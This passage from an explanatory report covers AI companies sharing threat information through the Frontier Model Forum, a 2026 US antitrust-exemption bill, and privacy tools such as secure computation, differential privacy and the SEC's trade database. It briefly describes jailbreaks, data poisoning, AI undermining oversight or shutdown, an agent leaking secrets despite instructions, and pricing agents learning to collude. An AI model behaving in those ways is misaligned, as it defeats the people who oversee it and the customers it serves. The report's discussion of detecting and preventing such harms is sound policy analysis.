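AI companies have the same difficulty as the Dutch banks, because an attacker who uses several companies' models leaves only part of the evidence with each. They are also competitors, so antitrust law limits what they may tell one another. In March 2025 six of them agreed to share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In July 2026 members of both houses of the US Congress introduced a bill that would exempt such sharing from antitrust law.

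### What the Forum's members share

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have a voluntary agreement to share threat information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three categories of information that the agreement covers.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), poisoned training data |
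| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously |

If Microsoft found a new jailbreak, for example, it could describe the jailbreak to the other five members, which could test it on their own models and train those models to resist it. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, such as evaluating models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents.

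The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a longer brief in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The brief reports that the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. It doesn't describe any of them or give the number of exchanges, so outsiders can't judge how much the sharing achieved. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already noted that very few details of the mechanism were public.

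The brief also argues that joining the scheme should not create a legal duty to report incidents to the government, because companies would then share less. They probably would, but without that duty six companies could know about a problem before any authority does. The Forum plans to admit other leading AI companies to the scheme and is exploring what to share with governments. For now, an attacker can avoid the scheme by using AI from a company outside the Forum, such as SpaceXAI or a smaller developer.

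### Distillation across several companies

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun to use the Forum to detect distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common, but the companies' terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

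A single company may have trouble spotting a laboratory that spreads its questions across many accounts. Suppose a laboratory wants three million answers and opens 30,000 accounts, 10,000 at each of three companies. Each account then has to ask only 100 questions, which an ordinary customer might ask in a week or two. If the companies compared their account records, they might find that the accounts at all three used the same network addresses and payment details, or asked the same questions.

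The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies that received the same prompt would get the same code, so they could find the match without showing each other the prompt. But an attacker can easily change a word, which produces a different code. A company could also work out a short or predictable prompt by hashing its own guesses and comparing the codes. Account details and network addresses can identify people, so sharing them raises privacy questions even if the companies don't exchange conversations.

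### Evidence that antitrust law deters sharing

The most specific evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, which appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. He said antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Bloomberg Law's report is consistent with this, as it describes information sharing to detect distillation but no joint response.

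The rest of the evidence is more general. In 2023, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law allows. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that OpenAI had asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown of AI development could be illegal. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say privately that company lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that such worries can prevent even cooperation that courts would allow. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, and suggests that fear of scrutiny may be the reason.

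Nearly all of this comes from companies that would benefit from an exemption or from people who support one. The Just Security article discloses that its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors on it. The article also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may keep companies from cooperating. A company that doesn't want to help a competitor can give legal risk as its reason for not sharing information.

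Still, the law is uncertain. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. A 2014 statement that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information remains in place, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that it covers technical details such as IP addresses better than newer problems such as jailbreaks. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but this often takes months, and no agency's assurance would stop a private lawsuit. In September 2026 a suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Because the suit concerns an alleged slowdown, it is little evidence of the legal risk of exchanging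 jailbreaks.

### The case against an exemption

Courts judge most cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits and harms to competition. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak would probably pass this test because it doesn't help competitors coordinate prices or product launches. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

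Agreements to delay a model are harder to defend. Suppose two companies each sell a chatbot for $20 a month, and one is about to release a much better version. If both agree to wait three months for more safety tests, the tests may prevent a disaster. But the second company keeps customers it would have lost, and each subscriber to either chatbot pays another $60 for the old version. The companies may have been motivated by both safety and profit, and a court would struggle to separate the two.

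An engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, claiming that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Supporters of an exemption can cite the case to show that current law might forbid a useful delay, while opponents can cite it as an example of the abuse they fear.

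For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts in November about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, which is easier to change than a law. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. The Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating the release of AI, so the answers apply more to delays than to warnings about attacks.

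Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had complained about the lack of guidance for businesses, also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

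### What the 2026 bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026. It would protect cooperation against six risks, which it defines as the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- Be stolen, distilled, turned into a weapon or otherwise used by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security.
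- Substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- Disrupt critical infrastructure in a way that is likely to have a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety.
- Substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to oversee it, control it or shut it down.
- Improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
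- Be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information about these risks, or help one another with software, data, equipment or staff, without telling the government. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI, but they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice naming the risk and describing the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay.

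A company that receives information must use it only for security against the six risks, and must have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. If someone sues, the company has to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. This test is demanding for the two chatbot companies because their delay also protects their sales.

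*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts. The bill does exclude these practices, along with exchanges of price or cost information, from its protection for information exchanges. But it doesn't repeat those exclusions in its protection for agreements to delay or limit AI. If several companies agreed to give a powerful model only to "trusted" customers, a startup they all turned away might call that a boycott. The companies would still have to prove that security was their purpose, but the explicit ban on boycotts would not help the startup.

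The startup might not know about the agreement. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret from the public and could use them only to decide whether to ask a court for an injunction ordering the companies to stop. It could get one if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the department showed that the companies' actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall. Harm to competition alone would not be enough.

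An earlier version would have given the government more power. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta proposed the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have added an exemption to the annual defence bill. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have sought an injunction if it found that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

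### The bill's progress in Congress

Latta also introduced the House version of the July bill, which went to the Judiciary Committee the same day (U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026)). Supporters have tried to speed up an exemption by attaching it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. Schiff and Banks also filed their proposal as an amendment to the U.S. Senate version. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which leaves it available for senators to call up later.

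According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October. The full Senate still had to vote, and the two chambers had to agree on a text.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies' statement that year did not fully reassure the companies, so Congress added an exemption 20 months later. An article in Just Security acknowledges that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but says it made the law much clearer.

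| | 2015 Act | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may share | Signs of cyber threats, defensive measures and related help | Information and help relating to six AI risks |
| Companies may agree to delay products | No specific protection | Yes, after notifying the Justice Department |
| Personal data | Companies must remove it if they know it is unrelated to the threat | No rule |
| Excluded from the antitrust protection for sharing | Price and cost information, customer lists and future competitive plans | Price and cost information |
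| Other laws, such as privacy law | The Act overrides them for the sharing it authorises | Still apply |

Under the 2015 Act, a company must check for personal data before it shares a sign of a threat, or use software that removes such data. For example, a bank reporting an email that carried a virus can share the sender's address and the attachment, but it should remove the name of the customer who received it. The 2026 bill has no such requirement, although an AI company's records may contain whole conversations. However, the bill exempts companies only from antitrust law, so a company that shared those conversations could still break privacy law or its contracts with customers.

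Two AI companies that compare suspicious accounts could easily learn which businesses are each other's customers. The 2026 bill would rely on each company's internal controls to keep that information from its sales staff.

The 2015 Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026, so its protection has expired unless Congress has renewed it again. The 2026 bill has no expiry date. It borrows some definitions from the 2015 Act, but its exemption doesn't depend on that Act's protection.

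### A medicine shortage spread across two AI providers

The 2026 bill is mainly about attackers, but parts of it could apply to an emergent harm that nobody intended. In the pharmacy shortage, if three of the six chains' agents ran on one provider's model and three on another's, each provider would see orders for only 390 packs. The two providers would have to exchange figures to discover that the wholesaler could not fill all the orders.

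The Forum's agreement would not cover this exchange, because nobody has attacked the agents or found a flaw in the models, and ordering medicine is not a dangerous capability.

The bill's definition of infrastructure risk is more promising because it doesn't require an attacker. It also refers to "artificial intelligence" in general, so a court could accept that several agents caused a disruption together. But the bill doesn't define critical infrastructure. Even if medicine supply counts, 90 patients of one chain going without a pack in one week is unlikely to be a significant threat to national public health. A similar shortage of insulin caused by thousands of pharmacies' agents probably would be.

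The two providers might not know which case they were in until they had compared their figures. The bill allows for some uncertainty because it covers the *potential* for harm and protects efforts to identify a risk. The providers could reasonably argue that a sudden rise in insulin orders justified a comparison. A permanent exchange of every customer's orders, in case something turned up, would be much harder to defend, and cautious lawyers might still advise against it because the companies would have to prove their purpose.

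For a first check, each provider would only need to give the other a single total, 390 packs, without naming the chains. Order quantities are not prices or costs, so the bill's exclusion would not apply. The chains might still object, because they had not agreed to let the providers use their confidential orders this way.

If the total showed a shortage, the providers could agree to cap their agents' orders at 110 packs each. That might count as limiting the use of AI under the bill, which has no waiting period, so the providers could notify the Justice Department and act the same day. But an equal limit could again leave some of B's patients without medicine. Warning the wholesaler would be safer because the providers would not have to agree on a limit.

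The bill would not help with pricing agents that learned to collude. If two of the four phone-charger sellers used one provider's agents and two used another's, the providers would have to compare prices and costs to see whether collusion caused the increase to $24. The bill excludes that information, and overpricing is not among the six risks it lists. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a market crash. The June amendment's definition of infrastructure risk included harm to "national economic security", but the July bill dropped those words. Companies that wanted to compare their trading agents' activity after another Flash Crash would therefore have to argue that a fall in share prices threatened security or public safety.

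## Adding up financial firms' risks without revealing their positions, and trade secrecy

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, US regulators could not add up the risks that the country's financial firms were taking. Even firms as large as the insurer AIG and the bank Lehman Brothers did not have to report how much they had borrowed or how badly another firm's failure would hurt them. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) argues that industry-wide totals of such figures could have given early warning. But a firm that publishes its positions helps its competitors, so the paper proposes that firms use cryptography to compute the totals jointly while each keeps its own figures secret.

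Financial firms rely heavily on secrecy because the US patent office long refused to patent most business processes. A drug company that publishes a formula can rely on its patent, but a trading firm that had to publish its methods would have no such protection and less reason to develop new ones.

### How sharing can end a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers almost any business information that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret and that is valuable because it is secret. A pharmacy chain's order history could qualify if the chain limits which staff can see it and has a contract that forbids the wholesaler to share it.

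The chain can also show its orders to a monitor that has agreed to keep them confidential. But the chain loses its property right in them if it gives them to someone who has no such duty, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). A monitor therefore needs confidentiality agreements in place before it receives any records. If the monitor shares what it sees with the other chains' agents, those chains must sign too.

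A company that receives a trade secret by accident is not necessarily free to use it. Suppose B's ordering agent mistakenly sends B's order history to A's agent. If A's managers have reason to know that the history is a trade secret and was sent by mistake, they generally may not use it. But B would have to show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect the secret. That could be difficult if B had chosen an agent that was known to leak, such as one that gave away a quarter of its secrets in tests despite instructions not to.

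### Secrets in the government's hands

Regulators routinely see trade secrets and have a duty to keep them confidential. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses one without legal authority commits a crime. The Monsanto case concerned how far a company can rely on such duties.

Pesticide makers must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data before they can sell a product. A 1978 law let the agency publish most health and safety data and use one company's data to assess a competitor's product. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, argued that the law violated the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution by taking its property without compensation.

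The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the amendment. Whether the government had taken it depended on the rules in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | Rules at the time | Would later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Explicit protection for data designated as trade secrets | Possibly, if Monsanto did not get adequate compensation |
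| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with later use and some disclosure expressly allowed | No |

The criminal penalty for leaks did not protect the oldest data, because it covers only unauthorised disclosure and Congress can authorise disclosure later. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed on this point and thought publishing the oldest data would be a taking.

Under this ruling, the government might have to compensate the pharmacy chains if it used their orders in a way that broke a government monitor's explicit promise of confidentiality. It could still go ahead, because the Supreme Court held that the lower court had been wrong to stop the EPA when Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. If the law had allowed that use from the start, the chains would probably have no claim. If they had to report their orders and got nothing in return, they might have a better case than Monsanto,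 since the court stressed that Monsanto had submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

Trade secrecy therefore does not prevent a regulator from collecting firms' figures and adding them up itself. Abbe and colleagues object that this burdens the regulator and works only if the regulator intervenes at the right moment. They would rather publish the totals, so that investors and firms can become more cautious on their own as risk builds up. They also hope that countries would cooperate more readily if no firm had to reveal its figures to a foreign regulator. Their method also avoids creating a central database that could be stolen.

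### Adding six orders that nobody reveals

Secure multiparty computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. One of the simplest methods is secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that look random.

Suppose the six pharmacy chains want to know their total order in the week of the late delivery. They use three computers run by independent organisations. Each chain splits its order into three shares that add up to the order modulo 1,000, meaning only the last three digits of the sum count. Chain A, which ordered 120 packs, picks 417 and 868 at random as its first two shares. These add up to 1,285, so its third share has to be 835, which brings the sum to 2,120. It sends one share to each computer, and the other chains do the same.

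| Chain | Order (secret) | Share sent to computer 1 | Share sent to computer 2 | Share sent to computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 417 | 868 | 835 |
| B | 140 | 706 | 291 | 143 |
| C | 130 | 38 | 554 | 538 |
| D | 125 | 963 | 672 | 490 |
| E | 135 | 245 | 119 | 771 |
| F | 130 | 580 | 907 | 643 |
| Last three digits of the sum | 780 | 949 | 411 | 420 |

Each computer adds up the shares it received and publishes the last three digits of the sum. The published figures, 949, 411 and 420, add up to 1,780, and its last three digits, 780, are the correct total.

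Computer 1 receives 417 from A, but this is consistent with any order from 0 to 999, because the other two shares could be anything. Even if computers 1 and 2 combined their shares, they could not calculate A's order without the third. The chains must choose a modulus larger than any total they might reach, since a total of 1,780 packs would have given the same answer as 780.

The method that Abbe and colleagues describe needs no outside computers. Each pair of firms privately exchanges random numbers. Every firm then adds the numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the numbers it sent and publishes the result. When the firms add up their results, the random numbers cancel out and leave the total of the secret figures. Abbe and colleagues prove that, if everyone follows the procedure, a firm learns only the total and what it can deduce by subtracting its own figure.

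### More than a total

A concentration index can show whether a total of 780 comes from six slightly enlarged orders or from one very large order among smaller ones. The index is the sum of the squared orders divided by the square of the total. The chains can compute the sum of the squares, 101,650, in the same way as the total, but with a larger modulus. The index is 0.167, almost exactly what six equal orders would give. If one chain had ordered 280 packs and the others 100 each, the index would have been 0.211.

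Another sum, the chains' total number of patients, could show whether they were stockpiling. In the version of the example where a hospital's new prescriptions raise B's patients to 138, the six chains have 638 patients. A monitor given only this total, the 780 packs on order and the supply of 660 could calculate that there was enough medicine for everyone. It could then advise each chain to order one pack per patient and three spares, or 656 packs across all six chains. B would get what it needed, and the monitor would never see any individual chain's orders or patient count.

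If the next total were still too high, the monitor would know that some chain had ignored the advice, but not which one.

### Tests and deployments

Abbe and colleagues tested their method on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, using quarterly figures from June 1986 to December 2010. The figures each bank would have published looked like noise, but their sum matched the true total. The Federal Reserve had already released the loan figures after a delay, so the test involved no secrets. It showed that the arithmetic works, but not whether banks would take part or regulators would have acted on the total.

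Companies have since used a related system, *SCRAM* (2020), on data that really was confidential. Lo also worked on this platform, which combines companies' figures about their losses from cyberattacks without disclosing them. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*, SCRAM identified three kinds of security failure, including failures to stop malware, that had each cost the participants more than $1 million in total. A security manager can use that result without knowing which company lost the money.

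The payment-messaging network Swift has tested similar tools against fraud with 13 banks. Participants could check intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time, according to AMLP Forum's *Swift with 13 global banks develop AI-driven privacy-focused tools*. This is close to what the Dutch banks wanted from TMNL. But the trials used 10 million test transactions rather than live payments, so they are weak evidence of how many criminals the tools would catch.

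The European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, wants national statistical offices to share one system for secure computation. In 2024 it gave the Estonian company Cybernetica a two-year contract, due to end in March 2026, to design and prototype the system. Cybernetica reports that the project, JOCONDE, showed that such a system is feasible. Eurostat's *JOCONDE* page describes a design that combines secure multiparty computation with protected areas inside computer chips, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

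Cost was a major reason for sharing. The presentation *JOCONDE MPCaaS* describes the technology as hard to deploy and dependent on specialist skills, and calls it wasteful to start from scratch for every pilot.

The computation itself can be quick. Abbe and colleagues' method for sums needs only two rounds of messages, which take a few seconds, and would be fast even with several thousand firms. Other calculations require far more computation. One of their methods measures how closely two banks' holdings move together without a third party's help. It relies on oblivious transfer, in which one side picks a value from the other's list without revealing which one. For 100 figures, each rounded to one of 1,000 levels, it would need on the order of 100 million transfers. Using a third party that helps with the arithmetic but learns nothing from it avoids most of this computation.

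*Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026), a review, finds that current methods are often too inefficient and fragile for real use, particularly in finance. Simple sums are the exception, and they are what a monitor would need to detect the pharmacy shortage.

### Differential privacy

Secure computation protects the inputs, but its output is exact and may reveal something about them. Eurostat (2023) treats protecting the data and protecting the published results as separate problems, and would use secure computation for the first and other methods for the second. One of those methods is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on disclosure that Clio lacks.

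Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in only one person's record. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) calls e^ε the risk multiplier, because including a person's data can multiply the chance of any outcome they fear by at most that amount. When ε is 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.105, so including a patient's record could raise a 1 per cent chance of being refused insurance to no more than about 1.1 per cent.

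The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors likely and large ones rare. The average size of the error is the sensitivity divided by ε, where the sensitivity is the most that one person can change the true answer. One patient changes the count of 638 by 1, so with ε at 0.1 the published figure would be off by 10 on average. It would have a 5.5 per cent chance of being above 660, which would make it look as if there was too little medicine for everyone when there was enough. With ε at 0.5, that chance falls below one in 100,000, but the risk multiplier rises to 1.65.

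Privacy also weakens with each publication, because the values of ε add up. If the monitor published the count every week for a year with ε at 0.1, a patient who was in the data throughout would have a total of 5.2. The risk multiplier would be about 181, so the guarantee would be very weak. More careful accounting gives a tighter limit over many publications, but with a small chance that the guarantee fails.

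Protecting a chain's order is much harder than protecting a patient, because a chain that can order up to 300 packs can change the total by that much. Even with ε at 1, the noise needed to hide one chain's order would put the published total off by 300 packs on average, enough to hide the shortage of 120. Among 6,000 pharmacies with similar orders, the total would be around 780,000 packs and an error of 300 would hardly matter. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to harms that thousands of agents cause together than to those caused by six.

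### Searching a network for a few people

Some investigators need names rather than a total. Police may know one member of a criminal group and want to find the rest through phone records, but the search will also cover innocent people. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns and colleagues, 2016) presents a search that identifies the members while limiting what anyone can infer about everybody else's contacts.

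An arrest can reveal private information about someone who has done nothing wrong. Pacific Standard gives the example of a person with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to an uncle who is a specialist in the disease and to a local physician. If police arrest both doctors for fraud related to the disease, the neighbours may wonder what connected them and guess that the patient has the disease.

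The search starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of each new target it finds, until it finds no more targets in the cluster. This step needs no noise because it reports only confirmed targets, each of whom is in contact with another target.

To find a separate cluster, the search scores everyone it has not yet investigated by how many contacts they share with the known targets. Ranking people by these scores might expose the patient who links the two doctors, so the search first adds random noise to each score. It then investigates people in ranked order until it finds another target.

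The loss of privacy depends on the number of clusters the search finds, not on how many people it investigates. With the noise that Kearns and colleagues used, each cluster after the first adds 0.05 to ε. A search that found five clusters would have an ε of 0.2 and a risk multiplier of 1.22.

They tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors who had appeared together, and on one of 956,043 scientists who had written papers together. The networks were real but the targets were not, since a simulated process of spread had chosen them. Kearns and colleagues report three kinds of result for the actors, and say that those for the scientists were similar:

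- When one cluster was much larger than the others, the private search found almost as many targets as an ordinary search for the same number of investigations. The risk multiplier levelled off at about 1.17.
- When the clusters were closer in size, the private search fell further behind, because it spent more of its investigations looking for new clusters.
- When all the clusters were small, both searches found few targets, and the private search found slightly fewer.

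The risk multiplier stayed below 2 in all three cases. So this kind of privacy can require little sacrifice when the targets are closely connected, though the experiments do not show whether real criminals or infected people are connected that way.

The guarantee is also narrow, because the noise limits only what outsiders can learn from the list of targets. The searcher still sees the whole network, including every innocent person's contacts. Kearns and colleagues also assume that investigations are always correct and that nobody notices them, but if police interview someone's colleagues, the interview itself reveals information.

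They acknowledge that a secret investigation is still an intrusion, and that their method can require more intrusion to give more privacy. In the extreme case, a searcher could investigate every person in the country without looking at the network at all, which by their definition would protect everyone's contacts perfectly. The Dutch data protection authority would hardly have accepted that as privacy, since it objected to searching innocent customers' payments even if nobody learned the results.

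The method also needs a target. It could help banks trace a money-laundering gang from one known member, but an investigation of the six pharmacy agents would find no culprit among them.

### False figures and revealing totals

A secure computation gives the right answer only if the participants enter the right numbers. Abbe and colleagues say that firms can already lie to regulators today, and that inspections and penalties would still be necessary. They expect firms to be more honest under their system, because a firm whose figures stay secret gains nothing by falsifying them. That is plausible for a bank that only wants to hide its strategy from competitors, but less so for a pharmacy chain that can get more medicine by inflating its patient count. An inspector would have to open some of the chain's records to catch this, though random checks on a few chains might be enough to deter the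 rest.

The other five chains can still pool their orders and subtract them from the total to find B's, which the scheme is meant to hide. They don't need to pool them if the monitor publishes one total for all six chains and another for the five that use the same AI model. Trade secret law may not help B, because the federal definition of improper means excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. The chains would be wiser to forbid such deductions in the contract that sets up the scheme.

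With only two participants, the method hides nothing. If two AI providers each serve three of the chains, each can subtract its own 390 packs from the total and learn the other's figure.

A computation that keeps every input secret can still help competitors collude, because its result can make cheating on their agreement easier to detect. Suppose the four sellers of phone chargers are keeping their price at $24 and each sells 250 a week. One week a seller's sales drop to 200. It can't tell whether customers are buying fewer chargers or a rival is offering secret discounts. If a secure computation shows that the four still sold a total of 1,000, the seller knows that a rival has taken its customers, and it can retaliate.

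Publishing a total could make it easier for sellers to collude, even if they computed it securely. Sending it only to a regulator would avoid this, but would give up the public warning that Abbe and colleagues wanted. Withholding the total would not always prevent collusion, either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes simulations in which trading algorithms learned to collude even though they could observe one another only imperfectly.

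Hiding data from competitors can also hide it from the regulator. SUERF's *Privacy in Wholesale Cross-Border Payments*, a policy note on a project to improve payments between banks in different countries, warns that stronger concealment may reduce what supervisors can see and make results harder to verify.

### Questions that someone has to ask in advance

Someone has to choose which statistic the firms will compute together, and a poor choice can be falsely reassuring. AIG, for example, had sold large numbers of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay. If all the firms in the market had added their net positions together, counting swaps sold as positive and swaps bought as negative, the total would have been zero, because every swap has a seller and a buyer. A concentration index of swaps sold would have shown that a few firms held much of the risk, but it would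 not have identified AIG, and a regulator would have needed that information to intervene.

This restriction also helps protect the firms from function creep. A monitor that holds everyone's records can search them for a new purpose without asking, but if the records stay with the firms, it needs their cooperation for each new computation.

But investigators often learn what to look for only after something has gone wrong. If police identify a suspect today, they need stored records to find out whom the suspect called last year. A committee of the US National Academies studied alternatives to collecting communications data in bulk for national security. It concluded that no technology could make a more targeted approach a full replacement for bulk collection, according to the Association of American Universities.

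The same difficulty arises with emergent harm, which often comes from an unexpected combination. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a live index of hedging in US share futures could have served as an early warning of the Flash Crash, but someone would have had to think of that index before the crash on 6 May 2010. Afterwards, investigators needed the records of individual trades to work out what had happened.

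## The Consolidated Audit Trail: one database of US stock and options trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a single record of the country's stock and options trading on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the Flash Crash. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build one. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is probably the nearest thing to a complete log of automated traders dealing with one another. It was not finished until July 2024, it has cost several times the original estimate, and the SEC now proposes to take control of it.

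Regulators already had records before the crash, but no single set followed an order from one market to another. Brokers responded to requests known as "blue sheets", first on paper and later electronically, but their responses listed completed trades and not cancelled orders. Nasdaq and the options exchanges had their own order records. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these sources was slow and prone to error, and some had no common identifier for matching their records.

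### Following one order

Suppose a customer asks her broker to buy 100 shares at no more than $50 each. The broker passes the order to a trading firm, which sends it to an exchange. Each company gives the order its own number.

| Seconds after 10 a.m. | Event | Who reports it | Order number in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | Customer places the order | Broker | B17 |
| 0.020 | Broker sends it on | Broker | B17 |
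| 0.021 | Trading firm receives it | Trading firm | B17, now T902 |
| 0.030 | Trading firm sends it on | Trading firm | T902 |
| 0.031 | Exchange receives it | Exchange | T902, now X55 |
| 0.032 | 60 shares trade | Exchange | X55 |
| 4.000 | Exchange cancels the other 40 at the customer's request | Exchange | X55 |

The database links B17 to T902 and T902 to X55, then gives the whole chain one number. Linking the records by time alone would be unreliable. If the trading firm's clock ran 30 milliseconds slow, the firm would appear to have received the order before the customer placed it. The SEC's latest proposal would allow most clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

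A separate code, the CAT Customer ID, stands for the customer and is the same at every broker she uses. It serves the same purpose as the Dutch banks' coded account numbers.

The SEC can search the database, and so can regulatory staff at the exchanges and at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that polices brokers. A FINRA subsidiary runs the database. Companies have until the next morning to report, so the database can help explain a crash but not stop one.

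### What regulators have used it for

The database is most useful when the evidence includes orders that never led to a trade. Suppose a trader wants to sell 10,000 shares priced at $50. He uses one broker to place orders on Exchange A to buy 50,000 shares he doesn't want. Other traders mistake the orders for real demand, and the price rises to $50.05. He then sells his 10,000 shares on Exchange B through a second broker for an extra $500 and cancels the orders on Exchange A.

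Suppose a trader places buy orders on Exchange A to push up a stock's price, sells the stock on Exchange B, and then cancels the buy orders. This is called spoofing. Exchange A has a record of only the cancelled orders, and Exchange B has a record of only the sale. The blue sheets, which are trading records that regulators request from brokers, would also show only the sale. The CAT links the cancelled orders and the sale to one customer code, and the SEC says that regulators use it to investigate spoofing.

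SEC staff have also used the database to reconstruct unusual trading. Their October 2021 report examined GameStop, a video-game retailer whose share price had soared in January as small investors bought in. The staff found that short sellers, who had bet on a fall, bought shares as the price rose but accounted for a small fraction of all purchases, although a popular explanation for the rise was that they were being forced to buy. No single exchange or broker could have calculated that fraction from its own records.

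In December 2022 the SEC credited the database with helping to uncover an alleged $47 million scheme. It said an employee of a large asset manager had tipped off an associate before the firm made big trades, so that the associate could trade first.

It is harder to say what regulators would have missed without the database. The trades in that scheme were completed, so the blue sheets would have contained them too, and an investigator who suspected the two men could have requested them. The database probably helped most by making the pattern visible before anyone suspected the men. But the SEC itself seems unsure how much it needs the database. In April 2026 it asked the public whether the CAT was necessary for its work and whether other sources would be enough.

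The CAT covers stocks and options but not futures, and official investigators traced the start of the Flash Crash largely to a big sale of share futures. A regulator trying to reconstruct a similar crash would still have to combine CAT data with other records.

### What it costs

The official figures below cover the central system. Brokers also pay for the software and staff they need to report to it.

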